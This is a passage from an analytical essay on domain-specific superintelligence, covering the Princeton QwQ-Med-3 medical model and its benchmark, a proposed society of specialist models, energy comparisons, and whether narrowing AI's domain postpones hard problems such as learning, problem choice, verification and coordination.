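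The definition relies on the word "utility" to limit SAI to important tasks, which excludes an infinite number of useless ones. The authors acknowledge that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But without a definition, nobody can say which tasks beyond human reach SAI has to cover, or give an overall score to a system that learns some tasks quickly and others slowly. Their own test of whether a goal can be assessed therefore depends on an undefined term.

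Despite the paper's emphasis on specialisation, SAI is not domain-specific. A system that can learn to beat people at any human task is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI require, and more capable. The DeepMind grid counts learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. The ability to acquire all these skills is general, even if each skill is specialised once acquired. If the paper is right, there is good reason to build specialists, but its argument gives no reason to think that SAI is closer than AGI.

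The paper doesn't prescribe a design, but it favours self-supervised learning, which learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions. It criticises the field's reliance on models that produce text one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation holds only if the model never corrects itself, but a model that checks and revises its work can recover from many early mistakes.

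### From a medical graph to 24,000 questions

Princeton researchers Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) work on specialist systems. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, they describe superintelligence as having enough depth to outperform the best human experts in specialised domains. They think general models lack this depth because internet text rarely builds a subject up from its basic facts, the way a textbook does. They therefore generate their own training material from a knowledge graph, a database in which every entry links two concepts by a stated relation.

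Their graph combines disease data from the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies, with a database of drugs. It has 9,958 concepts and 44,561 links. Two of these links form a two-step path in which diabetes "predisposes to" kidney disease and kidney disease "causes" anaemia. Diabetes can damage the kidneys, damaged kidneys make too little of the hormone erythropoietin, and without enough of it the body makes too few red blood cells.

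The method turns paths like this into training examples in six steps:

1. A program picks a starting concept, such as diabetes. To cover the whole graph, it gives each concept a weight of 1/(f + 1), where f is how often the concept has already appeared. An unused concept is therefore ten times as likely to come up as one that has appeared nine times.
2. The program chooses a path length of one, two or three steps and follows random links from the starting concept, never visiting the same concept twice.
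3. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the path and writes a short patient case with a question and four possible answers. For the example path, it might describe a tired, pale patient with long-standing diabetes and ask what a blood test is likely to show. The answer would be anaemia. If the case leaves out kidney disease, the reader has to supply that link.
4. Filters remove questions with broken formatting or with wrong answers that are too similar to the right one.
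5. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the question and the path and writes out the reasoning from the case to the answer. Its instructions forbid it to mention that it has seen the path.
6. Gemini 2.0 Flash and another model, Qwen 2.5-72B, check whether the question, reasoning and answer are correct and follow from the path. An example survives only if both approve it.

Dedhia and colleagues repeated this until they had 24,000 examples, spread evenly over the three path lengths. They used these examples to train QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. For each question, the model learned to predict the written reasoning and the answer, one token at a time. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, which took about 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They named the result QwQ-Med-3. To improve its answers, they can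 have it reason through a question up to 16 times and take a majority vote among the answers.

One experiment supports the idea that longer paths teach the model to combine facts. It compared a version trained on 8,000 one-step examples with a version trained on 8,000 three-step examples, using the same amount of computation. The three-step version scored substantially higher overall, although it did slightly worse on easy questions. An even mix of lengths did better still. However, the test contained no one-step questions, so the longer examples also resembled it more closely.

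Language models wrote, explained and graded the questions, and one of the two graders had also written them. Medical experts curated the vocabulary system behind the graph, but Dedhia and colleagues don't report that doctors reviewed the questions. In one published sample, the path ends with nitric oxide as a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs. Nitric oxide isn't among the four options, and the marked answer is sildenafil, a different drug that acts on the same biological pathway. Sildenafil may be a medically reasonable answer, but it isn't what the graph contains, so the path doesn't guarantee that the answer key is right.

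### How well the medical specialist scored

The researchers tested QwQ-Med-3 on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions they built themselves. It covers 15 categories from the International Classification of Diseases. Each category has 200 questions from paths of two or three steps and 45 from paths of four or five, which are longer than any in the training set.

Dedhia and colleagues present most of the results as charts. QwQ-Med-3 beat OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15 categories, and the group's models beat the open-source ones by 10–20%. The large commercial models were competitive on common diseases, such as cancers and heart conditions, but were further behind on less common ones, such as congenital abnormalities. QwQ-Med-3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it had learned from reasoning that Gemini generated, but Gemini didn't have the paths during the test.

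This result is weaker evidence of medical skill than it looks, because the same pipeline produced ICD-Bench and the training questions from the same graph. The researchers removed training questions whose paths exactly matched a test path or whose wording was very similar to a test question's, but they deliberately allowed paths to overlap in part. QwQ-Med-3 could therefore have trained on the links from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia and then been tested on a longer path that included them. The benchmark shows that the model can combine links it has learned, but it can't measure how the model performs on medicine that the graph leaves out or gets wrong.

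The comparison also let the open models, including QwQ-Med-3, reason through each question several times and vote, whereas o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt. Dedhia and colleagues defined difficulty by how often QwQ-32B failed a question, so QwQ-32B was bound to score badly on the hardest ones. It scored close to zero on those questions, where they report that the specialist's advantage over it was greatest.

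All the questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model can sometimes find the answer by eliminating the others. Doctors treating patients aren't given four options to choose from. The most important limitation for a claim of superintelligence is that the researchers compare QwQ-Med-3 only with other AI models on ICD-Bench. They report no test of doctors, so the scores can't show that it surpasses the best experts, or even a typical one. The researchers claim only that their work "takes a step towards medical superintelligence", which is more modest than the paper's title.

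Existing medical benchmarks give a better idea of how far the training carries over. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. QwQ-32B and QwQ-Med-3 used voting, and a dash means the paper gives no score.

| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | Medical part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before medical training | 87.1 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 91.3 or 91.6 |
| QwQ-Med-3 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 73.3 | 92.9 |
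| OpenAI o3-mini | 92.7 | – | 75.5 | 93.0 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 94.0 | – | 79.6 | 94.0 |

The medical training raised scores by one or two points on two benchmarks, made almost no difference on PubMedQA, and lowered the score by nearly two points on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Both OpenAI models beat the specialist on every benchmark for which the paper gives their scores. The paper gives two slightly different MMLU scores for QwQ-32B.

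Dedhia and colleagues say the gains are small because these exams mostly test recall, while their method teaches a model to combine facts. That could be true, but their own benchmark is then the main evidence for the skill they care about most.

A follow-up project addresses part of the problem by using the graph to check the model's intermediate steps. QwQ-Med-3 had learned to imitate written reasoning. In the follow-up, which *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) summarises, the group also rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for following the right links in the graph. A model that went straight from diabetes to anaemia would receive a smaller reward than one that also identified the kidney disease linking them.

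According to Belova and colleagues, the model trained on paths of up to three steps and then outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest tasks. Its performance also remained strong when the researchers shuffled the answer options, which makes it less likely that the model relied on the position of the right answer. However, the graph can check only the relations it contains.

### A society of specialists

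Because real cases rarely stay within one specialty, Belova and colleagues propose a "society" of small specialist models, each with deep knowledge of one domain, under an orchestrator that splits up a user's question and combines the answers. They define superintelligence as superhuman ability within a domain, and they count DeepMind's game-playing and protein systems as examples. Yet they often ask only for expert-level performance when they describe the specialists they want to build. Suleyman's statements about medicine also shift between superhuman and expert-level performance.

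Each specialist needs a graph or some other organised body of knowledge, such as a formal language for mathematics. Many fields have nothing comparable to the medical graph. For these fields, the group has developed GraphMERT, which learns from a small sample graph what kinds of relation to look for, then extracts a graph from good texts in the field. It records the source of each link so that people can check it. It can't yet discover new kinds of relation after training, and it still needs a language model to help put its output into words.

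The running example shows how the society would work when a doctor asks how to treat a patient with diabetic kidney disease. The orchestrator works out what the doctor wants and asks for any missing details, then divides the question among specialists in diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease, drugs and clinical guidelines. The order matters because the drug specialist needs the patient's kidney function to judge a dose. The specialists can also query each other. For example, the heart specialist might check whether a proposed drug adds to the patient's cardiovascular risk.

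Finally, the system combines the findings, looks for contradictions and checks the result against guidelines and lists of dangerous drug combinations. If it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person.

The last stage has to catch many errors. Suppose the orchestrator and five specialists each do their part correctly 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and the answer needs all six to be right. Without a check, the system is right only 0.95^6, or about 74%, of the time. In mathematics, a proof assistant could catch most of the errors. Medical guidelines are a weaker check, because they can expose a dangerous prescription but can't confirm that the diagnosis was correct.

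Belova and colleagues compare the design to Lego. A hospital could add a model for rare diseases, or replace the drug specialist when guidelines change, without retraining everything else. It could also trace an error to one specialist or to the orchestrator's choice of specialists. They cite MasRouter, a routing system that improved performance by 1.8–8.2% while using less computation by sending tasks to models of suitable size. This result supports routing, but it doesn't test a society of superhuman specialists.

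The authors expect that, as more specialists join, the society will approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary. Each specialist would still be limited to its domain, but a society that beat people in every domain would be a superintelligence by the usual definition, however small its models. It would also need an orchestrator that can recognise what any question requires, which may itself take general ability.

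### The energy argument

Belova and colleagues regard energy as one of the main reasons to build specialists. A model is trained once but goes on answering questions, and they cite an estimate that this answering takes 80–90% of all AI computing. A society of specialists would run only those that a question needs. If they were small enough, they could run on a phone or laptop, which would also save the water that data centres use for cooling.

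According to the paper, a long question to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, uses about 29 watt-hours in the cloud, while an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop answers a short prompt in about 0.4 seconds at 7 watts. That is roughly 3 joules, or less than 0.001 watt-hours, so on these figures the large model seems to use more than 30,000 times as much energy.

The paper warns against that comparison. The long question has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, while the short prompt has 64 tokens. The server also matters. The paper reports about 7 watt-hours for the same long question to the same model on Microsoft's Azure service, a quarter of the first figure. These figures show that short answers from small models use little energy, but they don't measure how much energy a society would save on the same task.

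A fair comparison would also have to count the energy used by every model that takes part. Suppose a general model uses 10 units of energy on a case and a small specialist uses one per consultation. If an orchestrator uses one unit and consults five specialists twice each, the society uses 11 units, one more than the general model. Voting also adds to the total, because a model that reasons through a question 16 times uses roughly 16 times the energy.

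The group's own medical specialist, QwQ-Med-3, is also too large for a typical phone. Its 32 billion parameters alone would need about 16 gigabytes, even compressed to four bits each, and Belova and colleagues give 8–16 gigabytes as a typical phone's total memory. The 14-billion-parameter model would need about 7 gigabytes, which is more realistic.

They propose choosing the model with the highest value of P/(E + λC), where P is its performance in the domain, E its energy use, C its financial cost and λ the weight given to cost. The formula sets no minimum for performance. If E + λC is 1 for a model that scores 60 and 10 for one that scores 95, the formula gives the weaker model 60 and the stronger one 9.5. They do say that a model should reach expert level, but the formula doesn't include that requirement. Even with it added, the formula would favour a cheap expert-level model over a much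 more expensive one that surpasses every expert, so it is a better guide to widespread, affordable expertise than to superintelligence.

Making AI cheaper to run may not reduce total energy use either. Belova and colleagues expect that if the cost fell by 90%, people would find new uses for AI, such as assistants that never switch off, and these would absorb the savings. They conclude that efficiency has to come with deliberate limits or a price on carbon.

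## The objection that narrowing postpones the hard problems

A specialist model could be cheap, useful and better than every human expert in its field without bringing superintelligence any closer. This is the core of the postponement objection, which holds that narrowing the definition puts off the hard problems instead of solving them. The argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence matters mainly because of abilities that work across domains, such as learning whatever a new problem requires.
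2. The narrower definition doesn't require these abilities.
3. A system can therefore meet the definition without having them.
4. So meeting it says little about how close superintelligence is, and the problems that made superintelligence hard to build remain.

The people who made the concept of superintelligence famous support the objection's premise. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that some profound issues arise only with machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". Suleyman agrees in his essay, where he calls "learning to learn" the ultimate skill of a general superintelligence.

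*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a "narrow and general dilemma" in which many AI systems excel at specific tasks but can't solve as wide a range of problems as people can. Testing a system on a few hard problems therefore doesn't measure its ability to solve problems in general.

Others have made shorter versions of the complaint. Michael Davis, a law researcher writing for UTS, asks what makes Suleyman's system a superintelligence rather than software that does some things very fast. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* objects that the word turns several capacities into one property that can simply be increased. The author asks whether intelligence means speed, recall, reasoning, understanding or sound judgement in unfamiliar situations.

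The objection applies most to advocates of specialisation who treat success in one domain as a sign that AI will soon exceed human-level performance at all tasks. It applies less to LeCun, who is hardly narrowing the goal to bring the date forward. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he considers people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". It also applies less to Suleyman, who keeps the broad meaning of "superintelligence" when he uses the word without a qualifier. His opinion piece, interest.co.nz's *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance at all tasks.

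How weak a sign it is depends on whether the developers succeeded with a general model or a specialist one. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, then learns that a general model has surpassed every mathematician. They think this was 90% likely if superintelligence is close and 60% likely if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. A chess engine that can only search chess positions would have been equally likely either way, so learning of one should leave the estimate at 20%. The claim that such success "says little" is therefore fair for specialist models but may be too strong for general ones.

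The claim that the hard problems remain needs checking one problem at a time, because narrowing the domain does help with some of them.

### Learning new tasks after deployment

Most AI models stop learning when their training ends. They can use information from a conversation or look up stored notes, but their parameters stay the same. A junior doctor, by contrast, gets better at the job every month and learns tasks that nobody taught at medical school.

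Some developers treat the ability to learn continuously as the main thing missing from current AI. At a press briefing for the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI will arrive when AI systems can learn continuously. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports the remark, and its author had never heard Altman point to that gap before.

Narrowing removes the need to keep learning in a domain that doesn't change. The rules of chess stay the same, so Stockfish can play superbly for years without learning anything new. For domains that do change, such as medicine, Belova and colleagues have a partial answer. Their society of specialists stores new facts in shared knowledge graphs and a memory of past events, so not every change requires a new or retrained model.

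Adding an entry to the graph might be enough for a new kidney drug, since the new fact has the same form as the old ones, but it wouldn't teach a model to read a new kind of scan. Someone would have to notice the need, collect examples and train another specialist model. Narrowing the domain makes the problem smaller, but it still leaves this part of the learning to people.

Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues avoid this part of the objection because they keep the hard ability in their definition. They measure their proposed form of intelligence by how quickly it learns new tasks.

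### Choosing which problem to work on

A system that can solve any problem still needs someone to choose a good problem for it. Choosing is hard because it involves comparing unlike things, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. A medical system might estimate that a new clinic would save 12 lives a year, but deciding whether the town should build the clinic, a school or a safer road takes more than medical knowledge.

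The same difficulty exists within a domain. A mathematician choosing a conjecture to work on has to judge whether it is within reach and whether anyone would learn much from a proof. Belova and colleagues list what a scientific discovery may require of their society: understanding the literature, modelling, simulation, robotics, experimental design and safety assessment. The list doesn't include deciding which question is worth pursuing.

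Suleyman's domain-specific systems start from social problems that people choose. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their goal to tasks with "utility" but do not define the term. In both cases, someone outside the system decides what matters.

Narrowing the domain postpones this problem, and many people would want to postpone it indefinitely because they think humans should set the priorities. But leaving that job to humans limits how much AI can speed up research. If scientists spend 20% of a project choosing the question and 80% answering it, a system that answers instantly makes the project only five times as fast. An intelligence explosion would also be much slower if humans had to choose every step.

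### Judging answers where no checker exists

A checker is an easy and reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics, a proof assistant can verify each step of a proof. A lawyer's advice to settle a case has no such checker, because nobody finds out what would have happened at trial.

When a domain has no checker, developers usually ask experts to grade the answers, which makes superhuman performance hard to recognise. Suppose an expert grades a set of yes-or-no questions and is right about 80% of them. A perfect system agrees with the expert only when the expert is right, so it scores 80%. A system that copies all the expert's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%, so training on these grades would favour it over the perfect system.

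A panel helps if its members make independent mistakes. If five experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the panel will repeat it.

Narrowing solves the problem only in domains where there is a way to check answers. Belova and colleagues think current language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have a rigorous formal structure, and they propose to build similar structures elsewhere. Their medical graph can be used to confirm that a drug treats a disease, but not that a particular patient should take it.

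GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence. They want standardised tests that reflect the complexity of real clinics before hospitals deploy such systems. More realistic tests would measure more of what matters, but someone would still have to decide the right action in each case.

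### Cases that cross the domain boundary

As well as crossing medical specialties, a clinical decision may depend on insurance and on how the patient behaves, as Belova and colleagues acknowledge.

Consider a woman with diabetic kidney disease whose doctor is choosing between two drugs. A medical specialist model knows the trial results and recommends drug A, which works better in patients who take it. But drug A is expensive and has an unpleasant side effect. With made-up figures for patients in her position, the choice looks like this:

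| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failures prevented per 100 patients who take it | 30 | 20 |
| Patients who can keep paying for it | 40% | 90% |
| Of those, patients who take it as directed | 70% | 90% |
| Kidney failures prevented per 100 prescriptions | 8.4 | 16.2 |

If the drugs help only patients who take them as directed, drug B prevents almost twice as many kidney failures. The model correctly answered a narrower question than the one the doctor needed answered.

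The domain therefore has to grow beyond pharmacology. To deal with cost, the system needs information about her insurance coverage, her other expenses and any expected drop in her income. To predict whether she will take the drug, it needs information about how she lives. For example, if drug A makes people urinate more often and she drives a bus, she may skip it on working days.

Discovering what the patient hasn't said is harder still. Asked whether she takes any other medicines, she says no. She takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, but she buys it at the supermarket and doesn't think of it as medicine. Ibuprofen can harm kidneys that are already damaged. To find out that she takes it, the system has to realise that her answer may be wrong and ask what she does when her knee hurts. It also has to know how people talk about their health, what embarrasses them and when they say what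 they think the doctor wants to hear.

By this point, the "medical" system needs a working knowledge of money, jobs and conversation. It may not need to surpass people at any of these, but it needs to be fairly good at all of them, and that is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

Developers could keep the domain of a model that recommends drugs narrow by adding three inputs: the price the patient can afford, the chance that she will take each drug, and a complete list of what she takes. Software can look up prices, and pharmacy records can help predict who will stop taking a drug. This design is sensible and handles the outside factors that somebody anticipated. But a nurse or someone else still has to get the complete list from the patient, which takes general ability that the model lacks.

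The problem of factors that nobody thought of is a version of the frame problem, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes as an AI's inability to tell on its own which factors in a situation are important. The frame problem arose in AI systems based on formal logic, and philosophers later gave it a broader meaning. Modern language models know a great deal about everyday life, including buses and supermarkets, so the claim that AI can't identify the important factors at all looks too strong. But that knowledge comes from broad training, and a model trained only on medicine would not have it.

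Cases that depend on factors outside the domain can be common even if each factor is rare. If ten such factors each matter in 5% of cases, independently of one another, about 60% of cases (0.95^10) stay wholly within the domain and the other 40% involve at least one outside factor. If the factors are concentrated in the same few patients, fewer cases are affected, but those patients may need the most help.

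In Suleyman's picture of medicine, AI makes the diagnosis and doctors turn to patient care. Davis objects that patient care is a doctor's most fundamental professional task. If the claim covers only diagnosis, the system can meet it and leave the bus driver's problems to someone else. Narrowing the domain postpones this problem, because the abilities it leaves out are needed again once the domain is wide enough to include treating her.

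### Combining specialists

A developer who wants breadth without a general model can link specialists together, but something then has to divide each question among them and settle their disagreements. A single-domain system doesn't have this difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues want to combine specialists where necessary, and say that the coordination must be "engineered rather than assumed".

Belova and colleagues give this job to an orchestrator. They acknowledge that a loose collection of specialists won't automatically work well together, because they may misunderstand each other, start from different assumptions or repeat each other's work. They also say the orchestrator can't rely on a fixed table that matches each type of question to a specialist. With 20 specialists, there are more than a million possible groups to consult, even without counting the different orders in which to consult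 them.

The orchestrator has to understand a question to divide it well. Suppose the bus driver types, "Can I stop taking these tablets?" She may be asking because she can't afford the next packet, because she felt faint at work, or because she feels fine and thinks she is cured. Each of these needs a different specialist, and one of them needs no medical specialist. An orchestrator that misses her reason for asking might send the question to the drug specialist and get back a correct explanation that stopping would be bad for her kidneys, which wouldn't address that reason.

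Settling conflicts between specialist models also takes understanding. Suppose the kidney specialist recommends a higher dose of a bus driver's blood pressure drug to protect her kidneys, and the heart specialist recommends a lower one because she has been fainting. A majority vote would give the same weight to specialists with little knowledge of either issue. Comparing the two models' confidence works only if 90% means the same thing for both, which is unlikely if different teams trained them. A rule such as "choose the safer option" doesn't settle whether losing kidney function over ten years is worse than fainting once at the wheel.

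Rules can settle conflicts that someone has foreseen, but the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of specialists. Twenty specialists make 190 pairs that might disagree, and 200 make 19,900. Many of these pairs will never work on the same case, but a person or system has to identify the ones that will.

The orchestrator therefore needs broader knowledge than the specialists it manages. Belova and colleagues describe it in one place as a "lightweight, general-purpose" model and in another as a model trained on a whole field, such as all of medicine. A field-wide model would struggle with the insurance part of the bus driver's case. A general-purpose model might handle it, but the society would then have a general model at its centre.

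The design could still work. Referring a patient to a heart surgeon takes less knowledge than operating, so the orchestrator may need only ordinary ability across many fields while the specialists supply the superhuman ability. Current general models can already divide many everyday questions into parts. But a society of specialists that relies on a general model isn't evidence that narrow systems can replace general ones. Building the specialists first postpones the problem of combining them, and solving that problem takes some general ability.

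Across the five problems, the objection is right more often than not:

| Problem | What narrowing does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new tasks after deployment | Shrinks it, and solves it in domains that don't change | New kinds of task need new training |
| Choosing which problem to work on | Postpones it | People choose, which limits the speed of progress |
| Judging answers where no checker exists | Solves it if the chosen domain has a checker; otherwise postpones it | Expert graders may not recognise an answer better than their own |
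| Handling cases that cross the domain boundary | Postpones it | People, or a broader system, notice and supply what the specialist lacks |
| Combining specialists | Postpones it | The orchestrator needs general ability, though perhaps only at an ordinary level |

### Human institutions also combine specialists

Belova and colleagues reply that human society faces the same problem and manages well. Nobody masters all of medicine, law, engineering and economics, so experts work together through institutions and shared records such as medical notes, technical specifications and scientific papers. No one in a large hospital understands everything that happens there, yet patients get treated. If people can reach broad competence by organising specialists, AI systems might do so too. Hospitals, universities and companies could each maintain the AI specialists in the fields they know best.

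The analogy leaves out that every human specialist also has general intelligence. A heart surgeon can notice that a patient is frightened, and a receptionist can work out that "a funny turn" might be an emergency. When the written procedure doesn't cover a case, people on both sides of a handover can use common sense. A hospital staffed by experts who understood nothing outside their own specialties would need a written procedure for every case.

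Specialist models built from general ones may keep some of this common sense. QwQ-Med-3, the Princeton group's medical model, began as a general reasoning model, so it can presumably still explain what a bus driver does. The comparison with human institutions is more persuasive for models like this than for chess engines. But these models have broad abilities despite their narrow training, so their success would again depend partly on the general ability that the society was supposed to make unnecessary.

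The comparison does support the more modest claim that people and specialist models together could outperform any group of people alone. The ITWeb piece asks whether the intelligence we praise belongs to the model or to the whole arrangement that makes its performance possible, including the people who correct its errors. If it belongs to the arrangement, a hospital can count as superintelligent even when nurses and managers supply the general ability its models lack. "Superintelligence" then describes the hospital more than the model, and the fair comparison is with a hospital that has the same staff but no AI.

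### When postponing is wise

Suleyman could accept nearly every verdict in the table and still defend his approach. He considers a general superintelligence too dangerous for now, so the purpose of narrowing is to leave out the general ability to learn anything. He told Albergotti that simply accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". If the missing abilities are also the dangerous ones, a developer has good reason to build them last.

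The benefits also start sooner. Suppose a general system would provide 100 units of benefit a year from 2035, and a set of specialists could provide 40 a year from 2028. The specialists would provide 280 units by 2035. If building them delayed the general system, each year of delay would provide 40 units instead of 100, a loss of 60. Building the specialists would therefore still be better unless the delay exceeded about four years and eight months. Someone who fears the general system would value it less, and might count the delay as a benefit.

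This is a good defence of the strategy if most of the benefits don't depend on the problems it postpones. A system that finds tumours on scans can help patients without knowing anything about their finances, but the bus driver gets little from the better drug until someone deals with its cost and her working day. So in medicine, the strategy works best for tasks with a clear boundary and worst for long-term illnesses that patients manage at home.

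Whether narrowing postpones the hard problems also depends on what other developers do. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, in which those who build less safe systems may be able to move faster. A company can postpone the hard problems for itself, but that won't stop a competitor from building a general system.

Even if postponing the hard problems is the right policy, that doesn't answer the objection's main claim about evidence. A developer who deliberately leaves general abilities out of a system can't also cite that system as a sign that general superintelligence is close.

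### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption behind the whole argument, which is that AI progresses from narrow to general to superintelligent. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems that mix superhuman skills with serious weaknesses "savants" and counts chatbots among them. Schneider warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

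A ladder needs a single scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence doesn't have one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on the weights its author chose.

The weights given to different tasks can determine whether an AI system scores above or below human level. Suppose a good doctor scores 100 on each of three tasks, while an AI system scores 300 at finding patterns in medical records, 120 at choosing treatments and 40 at getting patients to say what is wrong. With equal weights, the system's average is about 153, well above human level. With weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, the same scores average 90, below human level.

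Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider "human level" a poor milestone because people keep moving it. Chess counted as a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it. Human abilities are also an odd mix, since people learn languages easily but can't hold many numbers in mind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call humanlike patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and AI's patterns "strange intelligence". They expect AI to keep combining superhuman skills with surprising failures, sometimes within a single domain, and think this more likely than a system that beats people at virtually everything.

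If AI can transform medicine or science without ever having the full range of human abilities, the objection can't assume that domain-specific systems are at a low level and that the hard problems arise only at a higher one. It would also be a mistake to wait for AI to become "general" before taking it seriously.

But the five problems don't depend on a ladder of intelligence. Whether a system can find out about the ibuprofen is a question about one ability, and it remains open whether or not anyone calls that ability general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also support a central step in the objection when they say that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't justify conclusions about others. Their view is also a problem for domain-specific claims, because medicine contains many different tasks. "Better than doctors at medicine" therefore depends on how those tasks are weighted, just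 as "more intelligent than people" depends on how abilities are weighted.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn sceptics against treating one bizarre failure as proof that a system lacks intelligence. Their main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, cited such errors in 2018 as evidence that it is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point instead to 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of images that people can't see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

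By the same reasoning, a medical model that misses the ibuprofen may have broad ability, but the error still matters to the patient. Optical illusions seldom hurt anyone, partly because people designed roads, tools and warning signs for human eyes. Hospitals have had far less time to adapt to the mistakes medical models tend to make, so an error can be a good reason not to let a model prescribe alone, even if it is weak evidence about the model's intelligence.

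## What games, mathematics and code show

The claim that AI surpasses people is most believable for chess, mathematics and programming. All three have a checker, which the bus driver's treatment lacks. In games and mathematics, the checker covers correctness almost completely. In programming, automatic tests cover only part of what makes software good, so code shows what happens when the checker is weaker.

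### Training against a checker

A checker lets developers use rare successes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the checker identifies it. Without a checker, somebody might have to read all 500 proofs, most of them wrong.

Developers can also use the marks to train the model. They give it many problems, let it attempt each one several times, and adjust its parameters to make the steps that led to a pass more likely. The improved model solves some problems it used to fail, and those solutions are used in the next round of training. No expert has to grade the attempts, so the experts' ability doesn't limit the model's. If every attempt at a problem fails, the marks are all the same and the model learns nothing from them, so developers include easier problems that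 it can sometimes solve.

Go was the clearest early demonstration of domain-specific superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, began by imitating games between people. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and played against itself, with the winner of each game as its only feedback. It won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way. Because the rules determine who won, a system can discover good moves that experts would have marked as mistakes. These programs also met a demanding standard, since they beat the best players alive.

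In mathematics, proof assistants can provide the feedback that opponents provide in games. In Lean, the proof assistant most widely used in AI research, a proof is written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones. OpenAI trained a language model on this feedback in 2022. A forum post, *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, quotes the company's explanation that each new proof became training data, which helped the model prove harder statements.

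DeepMind's AlphaProof did this on a much larger scale. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each. Whenever Lean accepted a proof or disproof, training made AlphaProof more likely to choose similar steps. Even a bad translation could be useful, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. But people had translated the contest problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

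A checker can also give a score instead of a pass or fail. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for solutions to a mathematical problem, then modifies the programs that score best. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known result for 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The improvements were small, so AlphaEvolve did not beat earlier results by the large margin that Good and Bostrom require.

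### Known answers and open problems

AI has improved quickly on hard problems with known answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. When the set came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

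Hardly any mathematician could match that score alone, because the problems come from many specialised fields. Compared with a typical research mathematician, Astra is clearly superhuman at this task. But a test of problems with known answers can't show that a system surpasses the whole field, since somebody in the field had to know the answers to write the test.

Open problems remove that ceiling. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has a website listing 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made up of 68 of these unsolved problems, chosen by Bloom because he considered them both difficult and significant. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. It works offline,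 with a library of mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

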